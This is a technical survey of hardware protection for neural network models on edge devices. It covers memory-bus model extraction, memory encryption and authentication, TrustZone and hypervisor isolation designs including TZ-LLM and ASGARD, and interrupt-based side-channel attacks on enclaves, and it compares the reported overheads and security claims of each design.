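Hu, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, tested this idea on an Nvidia K40 graphics card running ordinary software. They assumed an attacker who watches the card's memory bus and the PCIe link between the card and its host. The link shows when the host starts each kernel (a piece of work for the card) and how much data it copies. The team used Nvidia's profiling software to supply the information that a probe would have collected, so the experiment did not test how well an attacker could capture it.

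A graphics card produces much messier traffic than the example above. One convolution can turn into more than ten kernels, and a typical network runs between 65 and 1,500. When the researchers tried to identify each kernel separately, they got about 30% wrong. They did better with a method from speech recognition, which uses the surrounding words to interpret an unclear one. Layers also tend to follow a predictable order. For example, designers rarely put a fully connected layer straight after a convolution, because two linear layers in a row make little sense. The researchers trained their recogniser on randomly generated networks and tested it on well-known ones.

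The error rate is the number of layers that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to correct the recovered sequence, divided by the true number of layers. It was 0.017 for VGG19, a simple chain of layers, and 0.132 for the much more complex NASNet. Size estimates were up to 98% accurate for most kinds of layer but less accurate for fully connected ones. The attack does not recover the network's weights, and several combinations of layer sizes usually remain possible.

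The team then used the recovered architecture of one network, ResNet18, to prepare adversarial examples meant to produce a chosen wrong answer. They created the examples on substitute networks and tested them on the original.

| Architecture of the substitutes | Success against ResNet18 |
|---|---|
| Mixed | 14.6% |
| VGG family | 18.1% |
| DenseNet family | 25.5% |
| Other members of the ResNet family | 43% |
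| Recovered from the traffic | 75.9% |

*Results from Hu and colleagues.*

The paper's headline gain of 50.4% is the difference in percentage points between the recovered architecture and the DenseNet family. An attacker who had already guessed the right family would have gained 33 points from observing the traffic, which is still substantial but comes from a single target.

Other researchers had already recovered architectures from the memory traffic of a simpler accelerator in 2018. Later attacks targeted accelerators that save time by skipping zeros, where the amount of traffic depends on the data as well as the architecture. In *NeuroPlug*, Shrivastava and Sarangi (2024) describe one of these attacks, HuffDuff, which infers filter sizes from the amount of non-zero data that specially chosen inputs produce.

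### Encrypting with a pad that changes

Most designs for protecting external memory use counter-mode encryption. The chip combines each piece of data with a pad, a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key:

ciphertext = plaintext XOR AES_K(address, version)

AES is a standard cipher, and K is a secret key that stays on the chip. XOR compares two bits and gives 1 if they differ, so applying the same pad a second time restores the plaintext. The version number changes with every write to the address.

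The pad does not depend on the data, so the chip can compute it while the data is still arriving from memory. Only the XOR then remains, which takes almost no time. If the chip instead encrypted the data directly with AES, it could not start decrypting until the data arrived. Equal blocks encrypted with the same key would also produce equal ciphertexts, and an observer could look for repetitions.

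A version must never repeat at the same address under the same key, because the chip would then encrypt two values with the same pad. XORing the two ciphertexts cancels the pad and leaves the XOR of the two plaintexts. For example, with the pad 10110010, the values 00000000 and 01000001 encrypt to 10110010 and 11110011. An observer who XORs these ciphertexts gets 01000001, the second value, without knowing the key. Pad reuse is especially dangerous for neural networks because many of their intermediate results are zero, and XORing a value with zero leaves it unchanged.

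Sharing a pad within a block causes the same problem. AES produces 16 bytes of pad at a time, so a 64-byte block needs four runs of the cipher. A designer might use one pad for all four pieces to avoid the extra runs. Xuan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* that an attacker could assume the most common encrypted piece was originally all zeros and recover the pad from it.

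Their own design runs the cipher once and derives the other pads by XOR with round keys, which AES computes from the main key. This saves hardware, but the security argument considers each pad separately. The XOR of two pads in a block depends only on the round keys, not on the address or version, so the scheme needs independent analysis before anyone relies on it.

### Why encryption also needs tags

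Encryption does not prevent tampering. If an attacker flips one bit of the ciphertext, the same bit of the plaintext flips when the chip decrypts it. An attacker who knows where a weight is stored could therefore turn an 8-bit weight of 0.5 into −0.5 without learning the key. To detect such changes, the chip stores an authentication tag with each block:

tag = H_K(ciphertext, address, version)

H_K is a checksum that nobody can compute without the key. The chip recomputes the tag whenever it reads the block and rejects the data if the result differs from the stored tag. Including the address in the tag lets the chip detect when an attacker has moved a valid block to a different address.

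Including a version number in the tag prevents replay, in which an attacker records a block with its tag and later puts both back. The old tag no longer matches because the chip checks it against a newer version number. Without the version number, the old pair would pass the check because it is genuine, and the device might run an outdated model or classify an earlier camera image.

Version numbers can't reveal that old data has been replayed if the attacker can restore the old version number as well. General-purpose processors have too many version numbers to keep on the chip, so they store them in external memory and protect them with a hash tree. Each entry in the tree is used to check several entries below it, and the chip keeps only the top one. Every level adds memory accesses, although a cache can avoid some of them.

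### The storage cost

A model of 78,208 bytes, which would fit on many microcontrollers, fills 1,222 blocks of 64 bytes. An 8-byte tag for each block adds 9,776 bytes, or 12.5% more memory.

Intel's SGX originally stored a 56-bit version number for each 64-byte block. For this model, those version numbers would take another 8,554 bytes, or 10.9%, before counting the hash tree.

With larger blocks of 512 bytes, the same model needs only 153 tags, which increase its memory use by 1.6%. The chip then has to fetch a whole block to check any part of it, which is wasteful for a program that reads from scattered addresses but suits a neural network that reads its weights in order.

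### Encryption without freshness

Intel later gave up some of this protection to cover more memory. According to *Seculator* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2022), the original SGX protected at most 256 MB, while the later server version covers up to 512 GB. The server version encrypts memory but has no per-block version numbers and no hardware protection against tampering or replay.

Without a version number, the same data written twice to the same address produces the same ciphertext. An observer can therefore recognise when a value returns, and an attacker can put back an old ciphertext that still decrypts correctly. Three attacks published in 2025, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, exploited weaknesses of this kind on real servers. Each used an interposer, a circuit board that sits between the processor and its memory module.

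Their targets were servers, but the same reasoning applies to a small device. Encryption without freshness (the assurance that data is the latest version) protects against someone who copies the memory once, as in a cold boot attack, but is much weaker against someone who can watch the bus for a long time or write to it.

### Letting the network supply the versions

A neural network accelerator can ensure freshness with less overhead because its writes are predictable. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) uses this predictability to avoid storing versions in external memory. Its design, MGX, needs two counters on the chip. One increases whenever the accelerator loads a new model and serves as the version for all the weights. The other increases with every new input, and its value followed by the layer number is the version for that layer's results.

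In the two-layer network above, the weights of the first model would all have version 1. For the third image, the first layer's results would have version (3, 1) and the second layer's (3, 2). If the next image reused the same memory, the versions would be (4, 1) and (4, 2). Many addresses can safely share a version because the pad also depends on the address.

To read a result, the accelerator recomputes its version number from the input number and the layer that produced the result. The attacker cannot change a counter inside the chip, so MGX needs no hash tree. If a layer writes partial results to the same place several times, each write gets its own version number. With 8 bits for the layer and 56 for the input, the counters last for 2⁵⁶ inputs, or over two million years at a thousand inputs per second.

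But the counters must not return to zero under the same key, or the pads would repeat. In *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020), a related design by the same team, the accelerator generates a new memory key whenever it starts a session and resets its counters.

GuardNN also protects against an untrusted host. The host chooses which operations the accelerator runs, but no instruction can make the accelerator output secret data unencrypted. The accelerator encrypts results using a version number from its own counters, and the host supplies the version number when the accelerator reads them back. If the host supplies the wrong number, the accelerator decrypts the data to nonsense and reveals nothing. GuardNN can therefore keep data secret without tags, but a user who also wants to verify that the result is correct still needs them.

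### What protection costs in speed

Conventional protection with stored versions and a hash tree adds broadly similar overhead across simulations of neural network accelerators. In the MGX paper, Hua and colleagues found that it increased memory traffic during inference by 29.0% and running time by 15%. The GuardNN paper, which used a different simulated accelerator, reports increases of 35.3% and 25%. Xuan and colleagues measured a 21.10% slowdown on a simulated accelerator modelled on the one in a Samsung phone chip.

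On graphics cards, encryption can be the bottleneck. According to Zuo and colleagues, graphics memory has a bandwidth of more than 160 GB per second, while an encryption engine handles about 8 GB per second. Even with six engines, encryption reduced instructions per cycle by 45% to 54% in simulated matrix multiplication. The gap is smaller for ordinary DDR memory, where buses carry roughly 6 to 26 GB per second, so this result probably overstates the slowdown on a single-board computer.

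Their design, SEAL, reduces the load by leaving the least important weights unencrypted. It also stores each version next to its data, so one access fetches both. The team chose the share of weights to encrypt by testing how well an attacker could copy the model or prepare adversarial examples, and concluded that the protection matched full encryption. That conclusion depends on the attacks tested, whereas full encryption doesn't require the owner to judge which weights are safe to leave unencrypted. SEAL does not address tampering.

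| Design | Reported by | Protection | How tested | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | Zuo and colleagues | Encryption of the more important weights | Simulated | 5–7% fewer instructions per cycle |
| MGX | Hua and colleagues | Encryption and tags | Simulated | Under 1% |
| GuardNN | Hua and colleagues | Encryption | Built on an FPGA | At most 3.1% |
| GuardNN | Hua and colleagues | Encryption and tags | Simulated | 1.05% on average, but 5% for VGG |
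| Seculator | Shrivastava and Sarangi | Encryption and one check per layer | Simulated | About 10% |
| 2026 co-design | Xuan and colleagues | Encryption and one tag per layer | Simulated | Near zero |

*Slowdowns are relative to the same accelerator without protection. The figure for Seculator combines two results from its paper: a competing design ran 22% below the unprotected accelerator, and Seculator was 16% faster than that design.*

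Only the version of GuardNN without tags has run as a complete accelerator on real hardware. The team built it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The prototype needed three encryption engines to keep up with the memory, and each engine increased the number of logic cells by 8.2% in one configuration. For a small device, the extra circuitry may matter more than the slowdown. The Seculator team laid out their encryption and version circuits with chip design software but did not make a chip.

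GuardNN's overhead figures with tags are hard to interpret. The text gives an average overhead of 1.05%, but a table in the same paper lists the running time for VGG as 1.05 times the original, a 5% overhead. The 1.05% average may be a misprint for 1.05 times.

Competing teams report much higher overheads for these designs than the original papers do. In the simulations for Seculator, GuardNN's performance was 44% below that of the unprotected accelerator. Most of the difference probably comes from the tags. Shrivastava and Sarangi simulated GuardNN with one tag for every 64 bytes and no tag cache, whereas its designers matched the block size to the size of the accelerator's transfers, which were 512 bytes in the prototype.

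Xuan and colleagues tested MGX on their phone-like accelerator and found slowdowns of 10.95% with 64-byte blocks and 2.90% with 512-byte blocks. The low figures therefore depend on large blocks. Shrivastava and Sarangi object that large blocks are impractical for many networks, because one layer may write its results in a different order than the next layer reads them.

Seculator avoids this by checking a whole layer at once. The accelerator computes a checksum for each block it writes and XORs the checksums into one running value. It does the same for the blocks it reads back. If the blocks are unchanged, the two values match, whatever the order of the reads. Each checksum includes the block's position, because otherwise an attacker could swap two blocks without changing the XOR.

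Xuan and colleagues use a similar method and choose blocks that fit the access patterns of both the layer that writes the data and the layer that reads it. On the phone-like accelerator, this added only 0.03% to memory traffic.

The saving delays the detection of tampering, because a layer's total is complete only after the accelerator has read the whole layer. A tag on each block exposes a change before the accelerator uses the data. The 2026 design provides the results of its checks only when the inference ends, which should be acceptable if the device waits for these results before it acts on the output.

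### Swapping on microcontrollers

Like these accelerators, some microcontrollers move models through external memory. In *Enabling Large Neural Networks on Tiny Microcontrollers with Swapping*, Miao and Lin (2021) ran networks far too large for a chip with 340 KB of SRAM by keeping the data on an SD card and loading it in pieces called tiles. The chip computed one tile while a DMA controller fetched the next. A chip with 512 KB took only 6.9% longer to process an image with VGG16, whose weights occupy 138 MB, than a hypothetical chip with unlimited memory. For AlexNet, the slowdown was about 50% because it spends more of its time waiting for data.

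Swapping to an SD card exposes data that would otherwise stay inside the chip. Anyone who holds the device can copy the card or watch the signals between it and the chip. Miao and Lin suggest protecting the data with encryption and hash checks, and note that many microcontrollers have hardware for both.

Tiles are convenient blocks to tag because the chip already loads each tile whole. With 128 KB tiles, a size the researchers used in their measurements, the weights of VGG16 would need about 1,100 tags. At 8 bytes each, the tags would take up less than 9 KB.

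How much time encryption adds would depend on the layer. In the convolutional layers of VGG16 that the researchers analysed, computation took at least 3.7 times as long as moving the data, so an encryption engine could run during the computation. In the large fully connected layers, the processor already waits for the card, and an engine slower than the card would lengthen that wait.

Preventing replay takes more care here than on an accelerator with DRAM. Counters like those in MGX would suit intermediate results, which last for only one inference. But the weights must stay on the card when the device loses power, so to detect an old copy of the model, the chip would need to record which version is current in its own permanent memory or somewhere else the attacker cannot reset.

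### What encryption leaves visible

Encrypted tiles and encrypted DRAM traffic still move in a recognisable order. In MGX and GuardNN, Hua and colleagues treat the architecture as public and protect the weights, inputs and results, which is reasonable if the owner uses a published architecture. They also argue that the traffic reveals nothing about the weights or inputs, provided that the accelerator does the same work for every input. HuffDuff exploits accelerators that break this condition by skipping zeros.

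Owners who want to hide a network's architecture have to disguise the memory accesses themselves. Oblivious RAM, a cryptographic method, rearranges data so that the addresses reveal nothing about the program. Hu and colleagues rejected it for graphics cards because it can increase memory traffic tenfold. Adding random traffic creates less overhead but is less effective. When Hu's group distorted the measured volumes by up to 30%, the average error of their recogniser rose only from about 0.08 to 0.16.

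Shrivastava and Sarangi explain why dummy traffic tends to fail. An observer can measure how often the accelerator reads a byte, how much other traffic passes between a write and the matching read, how long each step takes, and how much data moves in total. If the true volume of a layer is X and the defence adds a random amount N, the observer sees

Y = X + N

X is the same in every run. The observer can find the average or minimum of Y by repeating the inference many times. Anyone who knows the corresponding value of N, for instance because it is fixed in the hardware design and an insider leaked it, can subtract it. Knowledge of typical layer sizes narrows the remaining choices. The researchers report that they broke six earlier defences this way, with at most 60,000 runs each.

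Their design, NeuroPlug, also compresses the data before encrypting it, which changes the relation to

Y = CX + N

C is the compression ratio, which depends on the data in each layer, so the hardware design doesn't reveal it. The accelerator packs the compressed tiles into bins of equal size, leaves a secret amount of space empty, and spends the same time on every bin, so the observer sees a stream of identical transfers. The settings for the added noise are part of the encrypted model, so the owner can change them if they leak.

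For VGG16, the researchers estimate that an attacker would have to search about 10⁷⁰ combinations of layer sizes, compared with 10²⁶ without compression. Both estimates are for an attacker who tries the possibilities in order of likelihood, and a cleverer method might need far fewer attempts. In simulations, NeuroPlug was 15% faster than DNNCloak, the closest earlier defence, because compression reduces traffic. However, the extra circuits would take up about 1.6 mm², compared with 5.5 mm² for the accelerator.

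NeuroPlug still reveals whether a network has skip connections, which pass the result of one layer to a much later one. An observer can see the accelerator read the old result again, but cannot easily tell which layer it came from. Skip connections are typical of the ResNet family, and in the experiment by Hu and colleagues, using substitutes from the right family was enough to raise the success of adversarial examples from 25.5% to 43%.

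## Running a network in isolated memory

Encrypting external memory protects a model from someone who taps the bus or copies a memory card, but software on the processor can still read the decrypted weights. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The designer must choose whether to put the whole network in the TEE or only the parts that seem sensitive.

### What fits in the Secure World

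Kiri and colleagues' image classifier was too large for the secure memory of their microcontroller board, a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q with 192 KB of SRAM for the Normal World and 64 KB for the Secure World. The weights alone take up 76.4 KB, and the intermediate results need additional space.

The only reason the weights have to be in RAM is that the device stores them encrypted in flash to stop an attacker from copying them. If hostile software is the only concern, the weights can stay unencrypted in flash that belongs to the Secure World. Secure RAM then holds little more than the intermediate results, so much larger networks fit.

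Placing the whole network in isolated memory also enlarges the trusted computing base, the code that must be correct for the protection to work. In the version Kiri and colleagues used for comparison, the Secure World contained 34,865 lines of code, mostly from CMSIS-NN, Arm's library of neural network routines for microcontrollers. A flaw in that code could expose everything else in the Secure World, such as stored keys.

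### Moving the boundary while the device runs

*IP Protection in TinyML* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes STML, a system that runs whole networks one layer at a time in the Secure World of an STM32L562E-DK. This board, from the same chip family, has 512 KB of flash, 256 KB of SRAM and an SD card slot. STML keeps as many weights as possible in internal flash and stores the rest, encrypted, on the card.

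STML also changes how much SRAM each world has. When an ordinary task needs space, STML encrypts part of the network's working data, moves it to the card and hands the freed SRAM to the Normal World. If the network occupies N kilobytes and the Secure World keeps C, the amount to move is

max(N − C, 0)

One test network needs 120 KB of SRAM, and the experiment's three ordinary tasks need 181 KB together. If all three tasks had to stay loaded, the Secure World could keep 75 KB, and STML would have to move 45 KB out and bring it back later.

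The team tested seven small networks that recognise spoken keywords, detect anomalies, spot people in images or classify images. They need between 145 and 420 KB of flash. When a network fitted entirely in the Secure World, protection added 0.0026% to its running time on average. When it did not fit and each world had a fixed half of the SRAM, the average overhead was 15%.

An optimiser that runs on a PC beforehand reduced this overhead by 40% on average. It decides which layers go in internal flash and how much SRAM each world gets at each switch. It also replaces some layers with less demanding ones and retrains the network, within set accuracy limits. While one layer runs, the chip can load the weights of the next. Without this overlap, inference took 1.5 times as long on average, although the smallest networks were unaffected.

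The 40% figure reflects more than lower protection overhead, because the optimised version also runs a different, smaller network. In a separate test, changing the network shortened inference by 30% on average, twice the overhead that protection had added. An unprotected device could use the smaller network too. Still, the result shows that a developer can recover the time lost to isolation.

The paper describes encryption for the data on the card but no authentication tags or version numbers. Normal World software can also write to the card, so it could presumably corrupt the data or replace it with an old copy. STML's stated guarantee covers only the secrecy of the model, not the correctness of its results.

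### Hiding only some layers

In *SecureQNN*, Costa, Gomes and colleagues (2023) instead split quantised networks between the secure and non-secure worlds of a Cortex-M microcontroller. They tested one network for CIFAR-10 and one that detects people in images, and measured secure memory use and delay. A journal version followed in 2025.

Kiri and colleagues applied the journal version's split to their own classifier, putting the last three layers in the private part. That part takes up 38.6 KB, which would fit in the board's 64 KB of secure RAM. The other 37.8 KB is public. In their comparison of designs, SecureQNN scores well on memory and speed. They rate its protection against theft through repeated queries as partial, and it has no way to detect a forged result.

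When a network is split, the Secure World still needs the inference code to run the hidden layers. The Normal World also needs it to run the exposed layers, so the device may have to store the code twice.

In this example, an attacker who controls the Normal World can read the exposed layers, which hold almost half of the weights. They can also see the data that enters the three protected layers and the answer that leaves them, so they only have to imitate those three. This access helps the attacker less if the early layers came from a public model, because those layers were never secret and the owner's own training may be mostly in the protected ones.

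DarkneTZ, an earlier design for larger Arm processors, also hides the last layers, which are the most vulnerable to attacks that infer whether a record was in the training data. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Memory-Efficient and Secure DNN Inference on TrustZone-enabled Consumer IoT Devices*, object that an attacker can still alter the intermediate results of the exposed layers and cause wrong answers.

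Other designs disguise the exposed layers. *ShadowNet* (2020) transforms the weights of the linear layers, such as convolutions, and runs these layers in the Normal World, where they can use an accelerator. The remaining layers run in the Secure World. Since the two kinds alternate, the device has to switch worlds repeatedly during each inference, removing or reapplying the disguise each time.

In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) measured the delay this causes by imitating ShadowNet on their own prototype. Their reported ratios imply that MobileNetV1, an image classifier, took about 4.4 times as long with full protection as without any, and about 1.5 times as long with the switches but no disguise. The disguise therefore caused most of the delay. The measurement left out some communication between the two sides, so the full delay may be longer.

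The disguise may also fail to protect the model. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TZ-LLM*, cite research in which attackers used public pre-trained models to defeat this kind of protection, and note that most such schemes do not work with quantised weights. TEESlice, a later design, trains the network so that the parts outside the TEE contain nothing private. This requires changes to the model, and Kiri and colleagues point out that spreading the private parts over many layers can again add overhead from switching in and out of the TEE.

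### A whole network on a Raspberry Pi

The Secure World usually has little memory, even on a single-board computer. On the Raspberry Pi 3B+ that Xie and colleagues used, OP-TEE, an open-source operating system for the Secure World, provided about 16 MB. They calculated that three image classifiers needed 93.6, 133.1 and 144.5 MB, including weights, intermediate results and the memory for OP-TEE itself. Their design, Smart-Zone, enlarges the secure region to fit the model, using 9% to 14% of the board's 1 GB.

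Enlarging the region slowed every call into the Secure World because OP-TEE rebuilt its map of secure memory each time. A call took 2.0 milliseconds with 16 MB and 57.1 milliseconds with 500 MB. Smart-Zone keeps the map for the whole session, which cut the time per call to 0.14 milliseconds regardless of the region's size. The original software also spent most of its loading time generating random starting weights that it then replaced with the trained ones. Removing this step and making other improvements cut the setup time for ResNet-18 from 1,036 seconds to about 3.

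Xie and colleagues report that, compared with a version without their memory optimisation, inference was 3.13 times as fast and used over 66.5% less energy. According to their breakdown, however, the speedup came from better compiler settings and a new library of mathematical functions, not from the memory optimisation. The compiler settings made inference 2.54 times as fast, and the library raised this to 3.13.

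The comparison with a split network has the same problem. ResNet-18 took 52.8 seconds with only its last layer in the Secure World and 18.7 seconds with all of it there, but the split version seems to have run without the new compiler settings and library. Before these improvements, the fully protected network spent 55.9 seconds on its main matrix calculations alone, so the difference between the two times is weak evidence of how splitting affects speed.

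The comparison of optimised code in both worlds is a better guide to the overhead of isolation. For the network that used the least memory of the three, the protected version used 7.5% more energy per image and drew 0.6% more power on average, which implies it took about 7% longer.

Smart-Zone added 3,365 lines of inference code to the Secure World and changed 32 lines of OP-TEE, which already has 242,849. The experiment ran on a Raspberry Pi 3, which supports TrustZone's processor states but lacks the hardware to keep ordinary software out of secure memory. According to OP-TEE's documentation, this version is not secure. This limits what the experiment can prove, though the timings are still useful. A product would need a different board.

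### Giving a protected network an accelerator

STML and Smart-Zone run entirely on the CPU. Many larger chips have a neural processing unit (NPU), but it usually belongs to the Normal World, and its driver is often proprietary and written for Linux or Android. Moving the driver into the Secure World means rewriting it and trusting a lot more code.

ASGARD avoids this problem by using a hypervisor, software that runs several virtual machines and controls which memory each can reach. Moon and colleagues built it on the RK3588S, an Arm chip with an NPU. The network and the manufacturer's unmodified driver run in their own virtual machine, which the main operating system cannot read. The hypervisor restricts which memory the NPU can access and resets the NPU before passing it to another user, so that no data remains.

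This adds about 2,200 lines of code to a 12,000-line hypervisor. The model's secrecy also depends on the whole virtual machine, which the team reduced from 28.0 to 17.4 MB. That is far larger than the trusted operating systems on some phones, which Moon and colleagues put at 0.2 to 1.5 MB.

Most of the delay comes from operations the NPU does not support. When the NPU reaches one, it raises an interrupt so that the CPU can take over. The untrusted main system receives that interrupt first, which forces the protected virtual machine to stop and hand over control. ASGARD groups unsupported operations that do not depend on each other, so that one handover can cover several.

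| Model | Handovers per inference | Handovers after grouping | Added delay | Added delay after grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV1 | 1 | 1 | 1.39% | unchanged |
| InceptionV3 | 10 | 10 | 2.62% | unchanged |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 | 13 | 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 | 18 | 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder | 26 | 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder | 38 | 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

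*Results from Moon and colleagues, relative to the same model without protection.*

One protected model ran faster than its unprotected version, presumably because the unprotected version kept the default order of operations. The two Lite Transformer models, which process text, take only a few milliseconds to run, so each handover takes up a larger share of their running time.

### How TZ-LLM shares the accelerator between worlds

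Large language models pose a harder memory problem. Wang, Shi and colleagues tested four of them on an Orange Pi 5 Plus with 16 GB of memory. With 8-bit weights, the models took up between 1.0 and 7.9 GB. Reserving that much secure memory permanently would leave too little for everything else on the device, but setting it up for each request is slow. In a simple version, preparing the largest model took 11.6 seconds. Part of that time went to clearing one contiguous block of memory, because TrustZone hardware can protect only a few such regions.

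TZ-LLM takes advantage of the fixed order in which a network uses its weights. While the first layers run, it makes room in memory for the next weights, reads them from storage and decrypts them. Afterwards, it frees the memory holding the last weights first, so the weights the next request will need first stay in memory.

The NPU serves both worlds in turn. Its full driver, which with its dependencies runs to an estimated 60,000 lines, stays in the Normal World and handles scheduling and power. A second driver of about 1,000 lines in the Secure World does only what is needed to run a protected job:

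1. The secure driver prepares the job in secure memory and places an empty stand-in in the ordinary driver's queue.
2. When the stand-in's turn comes, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks the Normal World's access to the NPU's controls and redirects the NPU's interrupts to the Secure World.
4. It waits for any earlier ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory.
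5. It checks that the job is genuine, has not run before and is next in order, then runs it and returns the NPU.

Step 3 must come before step 4, or the Normal World could start its own job just before the NPU gains access to the secret weights. The ordinary driver can delay a protected job, but it never has access to the job's contents.

Across three benchmarks, TZ-LLM took 5.2% to 28.3% longer to produce its first piece of text than an unprotected version that also loaded its weights for each request, and then generated text 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. The overhead is much larger if the unprotected model stays in memory. In that case, Wang, Shi and colleagues report an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times for short prompts, because they require little computation that can run while the weights load.

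Software in the Normal World can still measure how much secure memory each group of weights needs and how long each NPU job takes. This may reveal the model's architecture, although not the weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggested hiding these patterns with dummy loading and dummy computation, but did not test either. Dummy traffic has often failed to hide similar patterns on the memory bus.

### Encrypted enclaves in flash

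Microcontrollers can also load protected programs piece by piece. Umbra, an open-source system still in development, does this for enclaves, which are applications isolated from the rest of the software. It stores them in ordinary flash as encrypted blocks. The chip's encryption hardware decrypts blocks into secure SRAM, and Umbra then moves them to a protected region where they can run. No one has reported running a neural network this way, but the approach addresses the same memory shortage as STML.

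In *A Formally Verified Secure Caching Mechanism on TrustZone-enabled Microcontrollers*, Bramante, Busi and colleagues (2026) checked the design with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of events an abstract model allows and looks for one that breaks a given rule. They assumed an attacker who controls the Normal World, including DMA transfers and a timer that both worlds share.

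The checker found two attacks. In one, the attacker restores an outdated block during a brief gap while the DMA controller changes its settings. In the other, the attacker keeps the shared timer busy and uses the resulting delays to infer which block the enclave requested. The team confirmed that both attacks were feasible on the actual Umbra software.

The checker no longer found either attack once the model included a monitor that locks the system when it detects suspicious activity. The proof covers this amended model, not Umbra's program code. To keep the check manageable, the model has only a few blocks, a simplified DMA controller and encryption that always works as a single step. A real monitor would also have to recognise attacks reliably. If it were too sensitive, an attacker could trigger it to stop the device from working.

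### Which attackers the designs cover

The papers on STML, Smart-Zone, ASGARD and TZ-LLM measured speed but supported their security claims by reasoning.

| Design | Attacks tested | Attacks argued about | Attacks excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| STML | None reported | Normal World software that reads memory or the SD card | Physical attacks, side channels, attacks on the encryption, denial of service |
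| Smart-Zone | None reported | A hostile operating system that steals or alters the model or its intermediate results | Hardware tampering, fault injection, side channels |
| ASGARD | None reported | Malicious DMA, a faked NPU reset, false or observed NPU interrupts | Physical attacks, side channels |
| TZ-LLM | None reported | Direct reads, malicious DMA, false replies from the Normal World | Physical attacks, side channels, attacks on the encryption, denial of service |
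| Umbra | Replay and timing attacks, in a model and on the real software; the fix only in the model | Hardware-level threats in general | Flaws in the trusted core, attacks on the encryption |

*SecureQNN is assessed above through the comparison by Kiri and colleagues.*

Umbra shows why testing matters, because its designers also intended to keep old blocks out and only a systematic search revealed the weakness. TZ-LLM and ASGARD likewise depend on carefully ordered changes of ownership, and neither paper reports a similar search.

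Physical attacks remain the largest gap in protection for devices that customers can take home. Wang, Shi and colleagues say TZ-LLM is exposed to cold boot attacks because TrustZone does not encrypt memory, and they leave the problem to future chips. TZ-LLM can also keep decrypted weights in memory between requests, which gives an attacker more time to act.

Software can partly make up for TrustZone's lack of memory encryption. GuardiaNN, described on ITEA's *Secure Deep Neural Network Inference on TrustZone* page, runs the network in the Secure World and also encrypts its data in main memory. It limits the overhead by accessing main memory as little as possible and using the encryption hardware that many devices already have. Arm's newer Confidential Compute Architecture includes memory encryption, but Moon and colleagues knew of no available chips that supported it when they published in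 2025.

Isolation on microcontrollers also depends on the hardware working correctly. Kiri and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Saß, Mitev and Sadeghi glitched TrustZone-M chips, meaning they briefly disturbed the chips to cause errors. The researchers used several glitches in a row to defeat protections against glitching.

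## How hostile interrupts expose protected code

A trusted execution environment stops other software from reading a model, but the protected code still shares a processor with that software. *SMARM+* (2026), a paper on checking the software of small devices, points out that on TrustZone-M both worlds run on the same core and share its interrupts. Whoever controls a Normal World timer can therefore choose when to interrupt Secure World code.

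When an interrupt pauses protected code, the code's memory and registers remain hidden, but the attacker can measure how long operations take and examine hardware that protected and unprotected code share. A chip could avoid the problem by ignoring interrupts while protected code runs, but then a protected program stuck in a loop would freeze the whole device.

### A password check with one secret branch

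*Provably Secure Isolation for Interruptible Enclaved Execution on Small Microprocessors* (Busi, Noorman and colleagues, 2020) uses a very short program to show what an interrupt can reveal. The program runs in an enclave on Sancus, an open-source security design for a simple 16-bit microcontroller. Its path depends on a secret at only one point, where it compares a password from the user with a secret one. If they match, it stores a value in the enclave, and otherwise it skips that step.

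In the first version, a correct password takes 18 clock cycles and a wrong one takes 16, so anyone with an accurate timer can tell them apart. The usual remedy is to add do-nothing instructions until both paths take equally long. An attacker then learns nothing from the total time, but the two paths still consist of different instructions. After the branch, the path for a correct password has two instructions, which take 4 cycles and 1 cycle, while the path for a wrong password has four, which take 1, 1, 2 and 1.

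| Measurement | Correct password | Wrong password |
|---|---|---|
| Total running time | 18 cycles | 18 cycles |
| First instruction after the branch | 4 cycles | 1 cycle |
| Time remaining after that instruction | 1 cycle | 4 cycles |
| Instructions in the whole run | 9 | 11 |

*Values from the balanced program by Busi and colleagues.*

This processor always finishes the current instruction before it starts an interrupt handler. If an interrupt arrives just after the branch, the handler starts three cycles later for a correct password than for a wrong one. A designer could make every handler start after the same delay, but the attacker could then resume the program and time the rest of it. An attacker who interrupts after every instruction can count the interrupts instead of measuring a delay, because the number differs between a correct password and a wrong one.

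Many sequences of instructions can have the same total running time. For example, ten sequences of 1-, 2- and 4-cycle instructions take exactly 5 cycles each. Single-stepping reveals the duration of each instruction in order, which tells all ten apart.

Loops widen the gap between what an attacker can learn from a program's total running time and what they can learn by interrupting it. Suppose a program processes an 8-bit key one bit at a time and takes slightly longer for a 1 than for a 0. The total time reveals at most how many 1s the key contains. If it contains four, 70 keys are still possible. An attacker who pauses the program once per bit can read the whole key from a single run.

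Imperfectly timed interrupts can still expose a secret if the program uses it repeatedly. *AEX-NStep* (2025) showed on Intel processors that the average number of interrupts over many runs can reveal which branch a program took.

### Delays, caches and buses

*Nemesis* (Van Bulck, Piessens and Strackx, 2018) introduced attacks based on the delay before an interrupt handler starts. Such an attack needs only a timer and an interrupt, so it works even on very simple processors. According to Busi and colleagues, it recovered passwords and PINs from enclaves on small devices. The delay depends mainly on which instruction the interrupt hit, so it doesn't directly reveal the data unless that instruction takes longer for some values than for others, as division does on some chips.

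On processors with caches, protected code leaves a second kind of trace. The address of each piece of data determines which part of the cache it can occupy. The attacker fills one part with their own data, lets the protected code run briefly, then interrupts it again. If reloading the attacker's data now takes longer than usual, the protected code has displaced some of it and must have used an address that maps to the same part. That address may depend on a secret, for instance when a program looks something up in a table, although the attack doesn't reveal the value stored there.

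Without interrupts, the attacker sees the combined effect of everything the program did between two measurements. Frequent interrupts reduce that to the effect of a few memory accesses. They also pause the protected program, which gives the attacker plenty of time to examine the cache.

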